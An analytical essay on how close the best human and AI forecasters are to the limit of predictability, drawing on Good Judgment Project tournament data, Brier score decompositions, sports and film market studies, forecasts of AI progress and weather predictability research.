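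Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He was less sure about conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these. To study questions about cause and effect, its researchers are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can load a saved game, change one thing, and play it again as often as they like.

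The same method could help with the dispute about the ceiling. Researchers can estimate the true probability that one side wins a game of Freeciv by rerunning it a thousand times, which is impossible with an election. They could then measure how far the best people and the best AI systems are from the limit. Since the real world is harder to forecast than a game, as Alexander notes, a small gap in Freeciv would not prove that the gap in world politics is small.

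## What the gap between ordinary and top forecasters shows

The AI Futures Project's argument from talent works only if the best forecasters' scores are spread out, not bunched just below a ceiling. The best records for checking this come from the Good Judgment Project, the team that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered in IARPA's forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015.

### How the tournaments measured skill

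According to the AI Futures Project, Tetlock began studying forecasts in about 1985. Experts were hard to score because they seldom made precise predictions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) explains that "might happen" could mean a 10% or a 90% chance. Experts who turned out to be wrong could also claim that the event nearly happened, or that it still would. Vague words also mislead decision-makers. In 1961, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), the US joint chiefs of staff gave the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs roughly a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better odds.

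IARPA's tournaments dealt with both problems by asking for probabilities on precise questions with deadlines, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Five university teams competed under the same scoring rule. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions. One of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, started with 2,246 people, recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. It required a bachelor's degree. Participants who answered enough questions received $150 for the first year regardless of accuracy, so the main reward for a good score was a place on a leader board.

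Tetlock and Mellers's team ran experiments inside the tournament. They randomly assigned people to no training, a course on imagining scenarios, or a course on probability. They also randomly assigned people to work alone, work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, work in a team, or trade in a prediction market. The probability course took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, and beware of overconfidence.

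After the first year, the researchers took the five best forecasters from each of the 12 combinations, called these 60 people superforecasters, and put them into five elite teams. Alexander noted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) that the top 2% is only a cut-off and doesn't show that superforecasters are a separate kind of person. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that tournament participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so the gap between superforecasters and the general public is probably wider than the gap measured in the tournament.

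### What training, teams and selection added

The 2014 paper uses the doubled version of the Brier score, so the table below halves its second-year scores to put them roughly on the usual scale. The table covers questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
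| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Forty-five minutes of training reduced the error of people working alone by about 8%, a small effect but a good one for the time it took. Working in a team reduced the error of untrained people by 17% in the first week of a question and 38% in the last, probably because teammates passed on news as it came in. Superforecasters' error was 38% lower than that of trained teams in the first week and 56% lower in the last. Superforecasters were slightly more accurate in the first week than untrained people working alone were in the last.

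Over the four years of the tournament, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than regular forecasters predicted events 100 days ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. AI Impacts cautions that this may not hold for other kinds of questions.

If the 60 superforecasters had just been lucky in the first year, they would have fallen back towards the average in the second. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found no such fall two years in a row. About 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, AI Impacts reports, whereas about 2% would have done so by luck alone. But part of their later success came from better teammates, an advantage the researchers gave only to them.

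Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question in the second year, against 1.6 in regular teams. Researchers counted a person's last forecast as current until she changed it, so a forecast made in September and then forgotten still counted in December. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of a question's life were right only about 70% of the time. Some of the gap between ordinary and top forecasters therefore comes from diligence, and a computer program could easily update every forecast every hour.

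In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament, objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters who worked largely alone in 2024. The results for teams are one reason for this objection.

### What weighted averaging added

The team also combined many people's forecasts into one. Its most successful method turned each probability into odds, averaged the odds using the geometric mean, and raised the result to a power estimated from past questions. If three people each say 70%, the average odds are 7 to 3, and a power of 2 changes them to 49 to 9, or 84%. Moving away from 50% makes sense if the three have different reasons for thinking the event likely, because together they have more evidence than any one of them. If they have all read the same poll, the combined forecast should stay near 70%.

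The method also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been accurate or put in more effort. The combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time, and beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%, according to the 2019 chapter by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues. The algorithm probably accounts for only part of that 60%, since the forecasts it combined may also have been better than the control group's.

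### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used the tournament data to study what kinds of error these methods removed. They explain their model with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing about the flips should say 25%, for an expected Brier score of 0.19. If she gets more information by learning how the first flip landed, she will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and her expected score falls to 0.125.

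Bias is a consistent error in one direction. If she doesn't know how either flip landed and wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she says 36% and her score rises to 0.20. Noise is variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose someone tells her about a flip of an unrelated coin and she mistakes it for the first flip. She will again say either 0% or 50%, but now the choice is random, and her expected score is 0.25, which is worse than if she had ignored what she heard.

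For real events, the model imagines adding up all the evidence for and against an event, including evidence that does not exist yet. The event happens if the total, Z*, is above zero. A forecaster sees some of the evidence, misreads some of it, and arrives at her own total, Z. With the variance of Z* set to 1, the definitions are:

- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*
- information = covariance of Z and Z*, which runs from 0 (she knows nothing useful) to 1 (she knows everything)
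- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts as they stood 30 days before each question was settled. The effect of removing one kind of error depends on how much of the others remains, so they averaged the effect over every possible order of removal. The table shows what share of each improvement came from each source. Scores are on the 0-to-1 scale. Starting scores for similar groups differ because the comparisons use different sets of questions.

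| Comparison | Brier score | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Trained teams against superforecasters | 0.14 to 0.08 | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| Untrained people alone against superforecasters | 0.19 to 0.08 | 50% | 32% | 17% |

About half of superforecasters' advantage over untrained people is that they are less noisy. Even the training, which Tetlock and Mellers's team designed to correct biases, worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Alexander's 2016 review suggests how noise arises. Asked how likely a war between North and South Korea is, one poor forecaster might think that North Korea is crazy and say 90%, while another might think that war is rare and say 10%. Which thought comes to mind first has little to do with whether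 there will be a war. Superforecasters break the question into parts and are less likely to make such large random errors.

Satopää and colleagues also estimate that if a typical comparison group became perfect forecasters, roughly 50% of their gain would come from eliminating noise, 25% from eliminating bias and 25% from having perfect information. These figures don't describe the sources of superforecasters' advantage. No real forecaster could get all of this gain, because being perfect would include knowing the future.

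*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), by the same researchers, applies the model to ways of combining forecasts. Simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, because people's random errors cancel out. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and make better use of information.

### Why a wide gap doesn't locate the ceiling

Two forecasters' expected Brier scores on the same question include the same irreducible error, because that error depends only on the event. The gap between their expected scores is therefore the difference between their reducible errors, and it would be the same if the irreducible error were much larger or smaller.

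Untrained people scored 0.19 and superforecasters 0.08, so at least 0.11 of the untrained people's error was reducible. Superforecasters' reducible error could have been anywhere from 0 to 0.08, and Narayanan and Kapoor claim that it is close to 0 for the best teams. The gap shows that ordinary educated people are not near the ceiling, but Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed they were.

The size of successive improvements is weaker evidence of a ceiling in forecasting than in the mile record. Training lowered the Brier score by 0.02, teams by 0.05, and choosing the best people and putting them together by 0.06. These gains did not shrink, but each came from a different method, and repeating a method would not produce the same gain. Teaching superforecasters the probability course a second time would presumably do very little.

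Reducing noise can improve forecasts only so far, because noise can't fall below zero. In the model, noise is 1.02 for untrained people and 0.28 for superforecasters. Entering the superforecasters' estimates into the model's formula gives an expected Brier score of about 0.13. If their noise and bias both fell to zero and they learned nothing new, the score would still be about 0.10, a reduction of only about a quarter. That proportion is rough, because superforecasters actually scored 0.08, better than the model implies.

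Any larger gain would have to come from information, including better ways of interpreting public facts. On a scale where 1 means omniscience, superforecasters' information was 0.60, against 0.32 for untrained people working alone. The remaining 0.40 combines facts that a better forecaster could have found or understood with facts that nobody could have known a month in advance, and the model can't separate them. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore argue that nearly all of it was unknowable, while the AI Futures Project could argue that much of it was knowable.

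A question from the tournament's first year shows how hard it is to draw the line. In September 2011 forecasters had to estimate the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often a four-month period had included such a clash, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams did worse on this question than untrained people working alone.

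No one could have predicted the stabbing in September, but someone who had studied fishing disputes might have had good reason to say 35% instead of 20%. That difference would have been reducible error. Mellers and colleagues concluded in 2014 that "no one knows how much further improvement is possible".

There is some evidence that superforecasters made avoidable mistakes. About ten days before questions closed, their forecasts became more biased than those of regular teams, because they pushed unlikely events too close to 0%. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to come first. If a forecaster says 0.5% when she believes an event has a 5% chance, her score will be slightly better 19 times out of 20, when the event doesn't happen. Her expected score gets worse, but only by about 0.002. An AI system that reported its best estimate would avoid this mistake but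 gain little.

### The Samotsvety record

A group that clearly beat other top forecasters would be more direct evidence of room for improvement at the top. Among the human forecasters these sources cover, Samotsvety, a small team, has the best claim to such a record. Its page *Team achievements* reports that it won the forecasting tournament CSET-Foretell, which later became INFER, in both 2020 and 2021. The tournament used a relative Brier score, which compares each forecaster with the other participants; lower is better. Samotsvety scored −0.912 in 2020, against −0.062 for the runner-up. In 2021 it scored −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for a group of "Pro Forecasters".

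Samotsvety quotes Alexander's description of the team as "around twice as good as the next-best team". Its own figures would make it about 15 times as good in 2020 and nearly 4 times as good in 2021, but none of these ratios means much. A relative score measures distance from the other participants, so if the field gets stronger, the ratio changes even when the two teams forecast as before. A score of −3.259 must be a total over many questions, since two average Brier scores can't differ by more than 2. A team that answers more questions can therefore build a bigger lead without being more accurate per question.

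All of this comes from Samotsvety itself, and the links to the results require an account on the site, though the team provides a screenshot for 2021. It also lists a fourth place on another site, Insight Prediction, which it says came from one large bet on the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Members' scores on the public site Good Judgment Open range from 63% to 82% of the median score, but good teams tend to recruit people who already have good scores.

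Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organizers who want to find the best forecasters to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions, and then pick the top 2%. Samotsvety's two tournament seasons are weaker evidence than that, but the team won twice, and in 2021 its members took first, second, fourth and fifth place individually, which is unlikely to be luck alone. This record makes it plausible that some people forecast noticeably better than other strong forecasters, but we can't calculate Samotsvety's average improvement per forecast from its lead without knowing the number of questions.

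## Estimating the room left above the best forecasters

How close the best forecasters are to the ceiling depends on how much error is irreducible, which nobody can measure directly for elections or wars. People have tried to estimate it from simple statistical models, past improvements in forecasting, and mistakes that good forecasters keep making.

### What a misjudgment costs

The formula for the expected Brier score, with q for the true probability and p for the forecast, takes two steps to derive. With probability q the event happens and the forecaster's score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it doesn't happen and her score is p². Her expected score is therefore

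q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q.

Adding q² and subtracting it again leaves the total unchanged but lets us regroup the terms:

(p² − 2pq + q²) + (q − q²) = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If a government has a 70% chance of surviving a confidence vote, an analyst who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the lowest possible. A colleague who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. The ten-point error adds 0.01, less than a twentieth of the colleague's score.

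Because the formula squares the misjudgment, being 20 points off adds 0.04 to the error and being 30 points off adds 0.09. Superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project scored about 0.08 a month before questions closed. If all their forecasts were 10 points from the true probability, an eighth of their error was reducible, and if they were 20 points off, half of it was. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim therefore implies that the best teams are usually within a few points of the best possible forecast.

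Nobody can measure the room left above the best forecasters directly, because the true probabilities can't be observed. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) makes this point about medicine, where a doctor sees whether a patient falls ill but never the patient's risk. The difficulty of the questions also affects scores more than moderate mistakes do. A ten-point misjudgment always worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, but if the true probability rises from 10% to 20%, even a perfect forecaster's expected score worsens by 0.07.

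Luck makes the room left even harder to estimate. In a simulation, Hoessly set true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and scored forecasts of 300 events at a time. A perfect forecaster usually scored between 0.144 and 0.190, and one who was off by up to 20 percentage points in either direction usually scored between 0.156 and 0.203. A score of 0.16 could therefore belong to either. If both answer the same questions, much of this luck cancels out, and comparing their scores can often show which is better.

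### What the forecaster may know

How much error is irreducible depends on the information available, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. If half of all troop build-ups on a border lead to an attack, an analyst who knows only this can do no better than forecast 50%, and her irreducible error is 0.25. A second analyst also has satellite photographs, which show field hospitals at half of the build-ups. If attacks follow 90% of the build-ups with hospitals and 10% of those without, his best forecasts are 90% and 10%, and his irreducible error is 0.09.

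The data scientist Mark Webster derives the general rule behind this example in *Decomposing the Brier score as simple expectations*. He calls the 0.25 "uncertainty" and the 0.16 that the photographs remove "resolution". If the second analyst misread his photographs, that would add a separate error.

A spy in the attacking country's cabinet would lower the irreducible error again. For someone who knew every relevant fact, the only remaining error might come from events that are unpredictable in principle, such as the quantum effects Alexander mentions. Anyone estimating the room above the best forecasters therefore has to state what information they assume is available. For the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor, the natural choice is information that a well-equipped team could get from public sources, though even this is vague. A provincial newspaper in a language nobody on the team reads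 is public, but the team won't use it, while an AI system might.

### Football, baseball and films

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) tested how much sophisticated forecasting adds to simple methods, using more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films. Reeves recalled in AGI Friday that he and his three colleagues at Yahoo! Research had become annoyed by the hype about prediction markets. They chose sports and films because results come in often and the markets are well developed; gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008.

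The simplest football model gave the home team a 58% chance in every game. A slightly better one added half the difference between the two teams' recent win rates. If the home team had won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors 8 of theirs, this model gave the home team a 70.5% chance. It ignored injuries, weather and everything else a gambler might consider. For films, the simplest model predicted the average takings, $8.1 million, for every film, and the better one used the number of screens and the number of web searches in the week before release.

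The table shows the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Lower is better.

| What they predicted | Simplest model | Better model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, margin of victory in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball, chance of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films, logarithm of revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The football market was 3% more accurate than the better model, and the film market 6% more accurate. In squared error, which the Brier score measures, these gains are about 6% and 11%. Even a poll that paid members of the public three cents per forecast predicted football winners about as well as the better model. Goel and colleagues also tried correcting the football market for any bias towards particular teams, but this didn't improve its accuracy. They concluded that a few facts capture nearly all the predictive power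 and that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction", which Reeves now attributes to chaos.

The results fit a low ceiling but don't prove one, because the market and the simple model would also have similar errors if both lacked the same useful information. For example, if gamblers in 2010 didn't know how to judge a quarterback's fatigue from video, the market price couldn't include it.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that sports are a special case because organizers try to make them unpredictable. He argued that nobody would watch "heightball", an imaginary sport in which the tallest player wins, and that leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Goel and colleagues had already tested this objection on the 37% of football games in which a team with a winning record met one with a losing record. In those games, the two football markets'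 errors were 13.0 and 13.2 points, against 13.5 for the better model, so the gap hardly changed. They also pointed out that nobody designs films to be hard to predict. Alexander was not convinced, because he thinks the data on geopolitical questions show that sports must be harder to predict.

His main evidence is a comparison with a baseline that assigns 50% to every question. Football markets beat this baseline by 0.04 Brier points, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, whose questions are mostly geopolitical, beat it by 0.13. The professionals have therefore already removed about three times as much error as would be possible if football's limit applied to their questions.

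This shows that the limit in football isn't the limit in geopolitics, but not how much room is left in geopolitics. Some of the 0.13 probably comes from easy questions, such as Alexander's example of whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. Always saying 50% is also a very weak strategy if most of the events don't happen. If 20% of the questions resolved as yes, someone who always said 20% would score 0.16, and the professionals would beat that score by only 0.04. Alexander doesn't report the actual share of yes resolutions.

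Alexander also argues that the markets' gains in the 2010 study were larger than they look. The football market improved on the better model by 0.4 points, half the gain that model had made from including data on the quality of the two teams. But on the film data, the same comparison supports Reeves. Data on screens and web searches reduced the error by 1.21, and the market reduced it by another 0.04, about a thirtieth as much. Alexander asked an AI system, Claude Code, to repeat the study with recent sports bets on Polymarket and Kalshi. It reported almost the same results as in 2010, even though the markets now have far more money in them, but Alexander couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for it.

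### Alexander's three anchors

Alexander then estimated the ceiling himself. He took three "anchors", cases in which something improved on its predecessor, and asked what would happen if AI improved on the best humans by a similar amount. His scale comes from Metaculus's comparison of AI systems with people. On this scale, answering 50% to every question scores about −20, an average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters score 30 and professional forecasters score 35. He puts Samotsvety, the team whose tournament wins suggested some room for improvement at the top, between 40 and 50. A perfect score is about 100.

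For the first anchor, he assumed that AI's lead over the best humans would match the markets' lead over simple models in the 2010 study, and got a ceiling of 56. For the second, he assumed that AI would beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beat ordinary superforecasters, and got 65.

The third anchor comes from chess. When computers first overtook the world champion, a handicap of one pawn was enough for the human to win again. The handicap has since grown to about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounded up to 3 because he saw no clear plateau. Three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He applied the same multiple to the gap between Samotsvety and the Metaculus professionals and got 85.

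All three figures depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. Alexander got 50 from the team's own record, which he calls "something of an advertisement", and one of his reviewers suggested 40 for messier conditions. He doesn't show his calculations, but 56 and 65 are consistent with starting from 50. The table applies the same steps to 50 and 40.

| Anchor | Alexander's ceiling | Samotsvety at 50 | Samotsvety at 40 |
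|---|---|---|---|
| Markets over simple models (6 points) | 56 | 56 | 46 |
| Samotsvety over professionals | 65 | 65 | 45 |
| Three times that gap | 85 | 95 | 55 |

If Samotsvety's true score is 40, the whole range lies between 45 and 55, below Alexander's lowest figure. The chess anchor changes most because it triples an uncertain gap.

Chess may also be a poor anchor because it involves no chance. A player's distance from perfect play is entirely reducible error, while an election may be partly a matter of chance however well someone analyses it. Some of Alexander's draft readers objected that AI systems can practise chess against themselves but can't practise elections. He answered that he was using chess to see how close top humans get to perfection, not how easily AI could be built to do better. His answer resolves their objection but doesn't address the role of chance in elections.

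The market anchor is based on the assumption that AI will repeat a gain that Reeves cites as a sign of diminishing returns. If returns are diminishing, the next gain should be smaller. Alexander admits that he guessed some of the scores with "napkin-math" and increasingly relied on AI systems to do it. He also notes that the person who added the specialized AI forecasters to his graph works for FutureSearch, which sells such a forecaster.

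To make the anchors more familiar, Alexander estimated what probability an AI system at each ceiling would give, on average, to an event that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50%. His estimates are 54% at the first ceiling, 56% at the second and 62% at the third. These numbers look small partly because they are averages. A well-calibrated AI system that gave 64% on half of all markets at 50%, and 36% on the other half, would average 54% on the events that happened, because it would sometimes be on the wrong side. Its expected Brier score would be about 0.02 better than the market's. An average of 62% would correspond to forecasts of about 75% or 25%, for a gain of 0.06. These figures don't measure how much money such gains would make or how much they would improve decisions.

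Alexander offers the anchors as what would happen if AI brought gains like those from earlier advances, and says the true figure could be very different. His odds of "about 70-30" that AI will go far beyond top humans don't come from the anchors. At the low end, the two sides might not disagree, because Reeves expects AI to become slightly superhuman and could reasonably describe a score six points above Samotsvety's that way.

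The anchors will also be hard to test in the near term. If the trend Alexander described in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 continues, the best AI forecasters would reach about 53 by July 2028, when he expects a decisive answer. That score would be well above the professionals' but below all three of his ceilings, so it couldn't show which ceiling was right.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Alexander suspects that some questions, such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, have almost no irreducible error. Someone who fully understood AI and economics might work out the answer, barring accidents like an asteroid strike. If so, AI progress is a good place to look for reducible error. Good forecasters have made large errors in predicting it.

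In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. Of these, 38 have now resolved. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports, the participants gave low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

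| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A later panel made a similar mistake. In late 2025, the median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That figure is rough because, as a reader noted, it meant solving 5 of 15 problems.

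Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also describes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. He gives two reasons for his low early forecasts. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also failed to appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. Even an excellent forecaster might have been uncertain about which trend would continue, but the second mistake was an error of reasoning that he could fix without new information.

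A good forecaster should sometimes be surprised by an event she thought unlikely and sometimes by the absence of one she thought likely. If her surprises nearly always go the same way, she could reduce her error by shifting her forecasts. The evidence for this kind of error can look strong. If the superforecasters' four probabilities were correct and the four results were independent, all four would happen together about once in 32,000 tries.

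But the results were not independent, because the same advances in language models helped with all four. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten in autumn 2026 that some experts had told him the whole run might be one big correlated failure. A forecaster who is right to give something a 95% chance will still be wrong one time in 20. If a single cause produced all four results, their joint probability could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, which is unlikely but not absurd. On this view, forecasters should expect AI progress to return to a more ordinary pace.

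The reply works best for forecasts made at the same time. By late 2025, everyone could see that the 2022 forecasts had been too low, so the next panel could have allowed for it. An error that someone could have predicted from earlier errors is reducible. But a run of misses in one direction doesn't prove bad judgment. If a forecaster had good reason each year to think progress was as likely to slow down as to continue, she would still have a 1 in 16 chance of being surprised by fast progress four years in a row.

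Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which 421 people, most with some experience in AI, forecast AI progress in 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of machine learning research, but too optimistic about a test of fixing software bugs, where they expected 88% and the result was 80.9%. They were too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%, and they predicted $16 billion of annualized revenue for three leading AI companies, about half the real figure. The survey shows that people outside the AI companies could forecast some of the progress well, but it doesn't prove that superforecasters could have done as well in 2022, because forecasting three years ahead is harder than forecasting one.

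Company leaders did well too. Todd finds that they were only a little too optimistic, and that outsiders could have done pretty well by assuming that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Some leaders had seen unreleased models, so part of their advantage may have been private information rather than better judgment.

The most striking recent example is still uncertain. Alexander says that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved another, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd cautions that formal validation could take several years, and Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle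 Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported in December that nobody had claimed the money. Whether the forecasters were wrong depends on whether the proof is correct and how the question defines "solve".

Alexander also reports a competing explanation, that the usual method of good forecasters fails for AI. They start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly. This works better for elections than starting from a big theory, but for AI it may have been better to start from the theory that capabilities improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data. If that is correct, superforecasters have plenty of reducible error about AI, and perhaps about other fields that change quickly. The explanation has little bearing on elections and wars, which Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers and where the usual method has a good record.

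The tournament results also complicate the idea that superforecasters just needed to be bolder, because they were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, neither individual superforecasters and experts nor the group's pooled forecast beat a rule that simply continued the current trend, whereas the football markets did beat the simple model. The Institute attributes the tournament result partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly. The forecasters made large mistakes on some questions, so the rule's success doesn't mean that they were close to the limit.

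AI systems haven't yet removed this kind of error. Alexander says the best AI forecasters underestimated AI progress, as the best humans did. He asked researchers at the Institute whether telling an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly would fix this. They said the forecaster then raises its estimates on every question about AI without really working out what the assumption implies.

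## What weather forecasting shows about predictability limits

Weather is the standard example of something that nobody can predict far ahead, however clever they are. Reeves compares most predictions to predicting next month's weather. Meteorologists can study the limits of their forecasts more directly than political forecasters can, because they have equations for how air moves and soon find out whether a forecast was right.

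### Why better measurements buy less and less time

The physicist Tim Palmer explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that people use "butterfly effect" for two different ideas. One is ordinary chaos, in which small errors in the starting state grow, but forecasters can predict as far ahead as they like if they measure that state accurately enough. If errors double every three days, halving the starting error always adds three days to the forecast.

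The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that two nearly identical states of the atmosphere would become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a limited time, and that making the initial difference smaller would not lengthen that time. This is because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones, then spread to the larger features. According to Palmer, Lorenz noted that errors in the position of a low-pressure system double about every three days, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still.

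Palmer illustrates the consequence with weather models, which divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat the air in each box as uniform. In the best global models, the boxes are about 10 km wide. If forecasts are useful for 7 days, and the remaining errors grow twice as fast each time the boxes shrink by half, then halving their width once would add 3.5 days, halving it again would add 1.75, and so on. The total would approach 14 days but never exceed it, however powerful the computer.

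The limit depends on the size of the weather feature. Using a simple mathematical model, Lorenz estimated that forecasters could predict individual cumulus clouds about an hour ahead, weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead. The equations involve no chance, so a forecaster who knew the starting state perfectly might be able to predict indefinitely far ahead, but any error, however small, restores the limit. Palmer adds that nobody has proved that the equations of fluid flow behave this way. If they do, the irreducible error in weather forecasts comes from facts that nobody could ever collect in full.

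The usual two-week estimate of the predictability limit is older than Lorenz's paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 study of an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days.

### How much room is left

Meteorologists often measure a forecast by how well it predicts departures from normal in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. They usually count a forecast as useful until the correlation between the predicted and actual departures drops below 0.6. By this measure, the best forecasts were useful for about 7 days in the late 1980s and about 10 days by 2018, according to *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). Forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone tracks improved even more, with a smaller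 average error five days ahead in 2016 than two days ahead in 1990. Lorenz judged in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982) that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, and they roughly did.

To estimate how much further ahead weather could be forecast, Zhang and colleagues ran the European weather centre's model ten times from each of six starting dates. They varied the starting conditions between runs by as much as the uncertainty in real measurements. After 10 to 12 days, the runs differed from each other as much as randomly chosen weather states from the same season. When they made the starting differences ten times smaller, the runs took 14 to 15 days to diverge that much.

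In January 2016, for example, northern Europe was unusually cold and temperatures in most of the United States were close to normal. A forecast started 15 days earlier, with one of these tiny changes to its starting state, predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States.

Zhang and colleagues describe the growth of errors with the equation

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε),

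where ε is the error as a share of its maximum, α is the rate at which errors in large weather systems grow, and β is the error that small processes such as thunderstorms feed in. Without β, a tiny error grows slowly at first because its growth is proportional to its size. With β, even an error of almost zero starts growing at a fixed rate. The table shows how long the error takes to reach half its maximum, using α = 0.5 per day and β = 0.002 per day, values chosen for illustration. The equation measures error in squared wind speed, so each row represents a tenfold improvement in measuring the wind.

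| Starting error (share of maximum) | Days, with β = 0.002 | Days, with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| 0.02% | 10.9 | 17.0 |
| 0.0002% | 11.0 | 26.2 |

Each improvement adds another nine days in the last column, but in the middle column the first adds three and a half days and the next adds about two hours. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted the equation to their own runs. They estimate that cutting today's starting error by 20% would add about one day of useful forecast, cutting it by half would add two, and cutting it by 90% would add up to five. Further cuts might add only hours or minutes.

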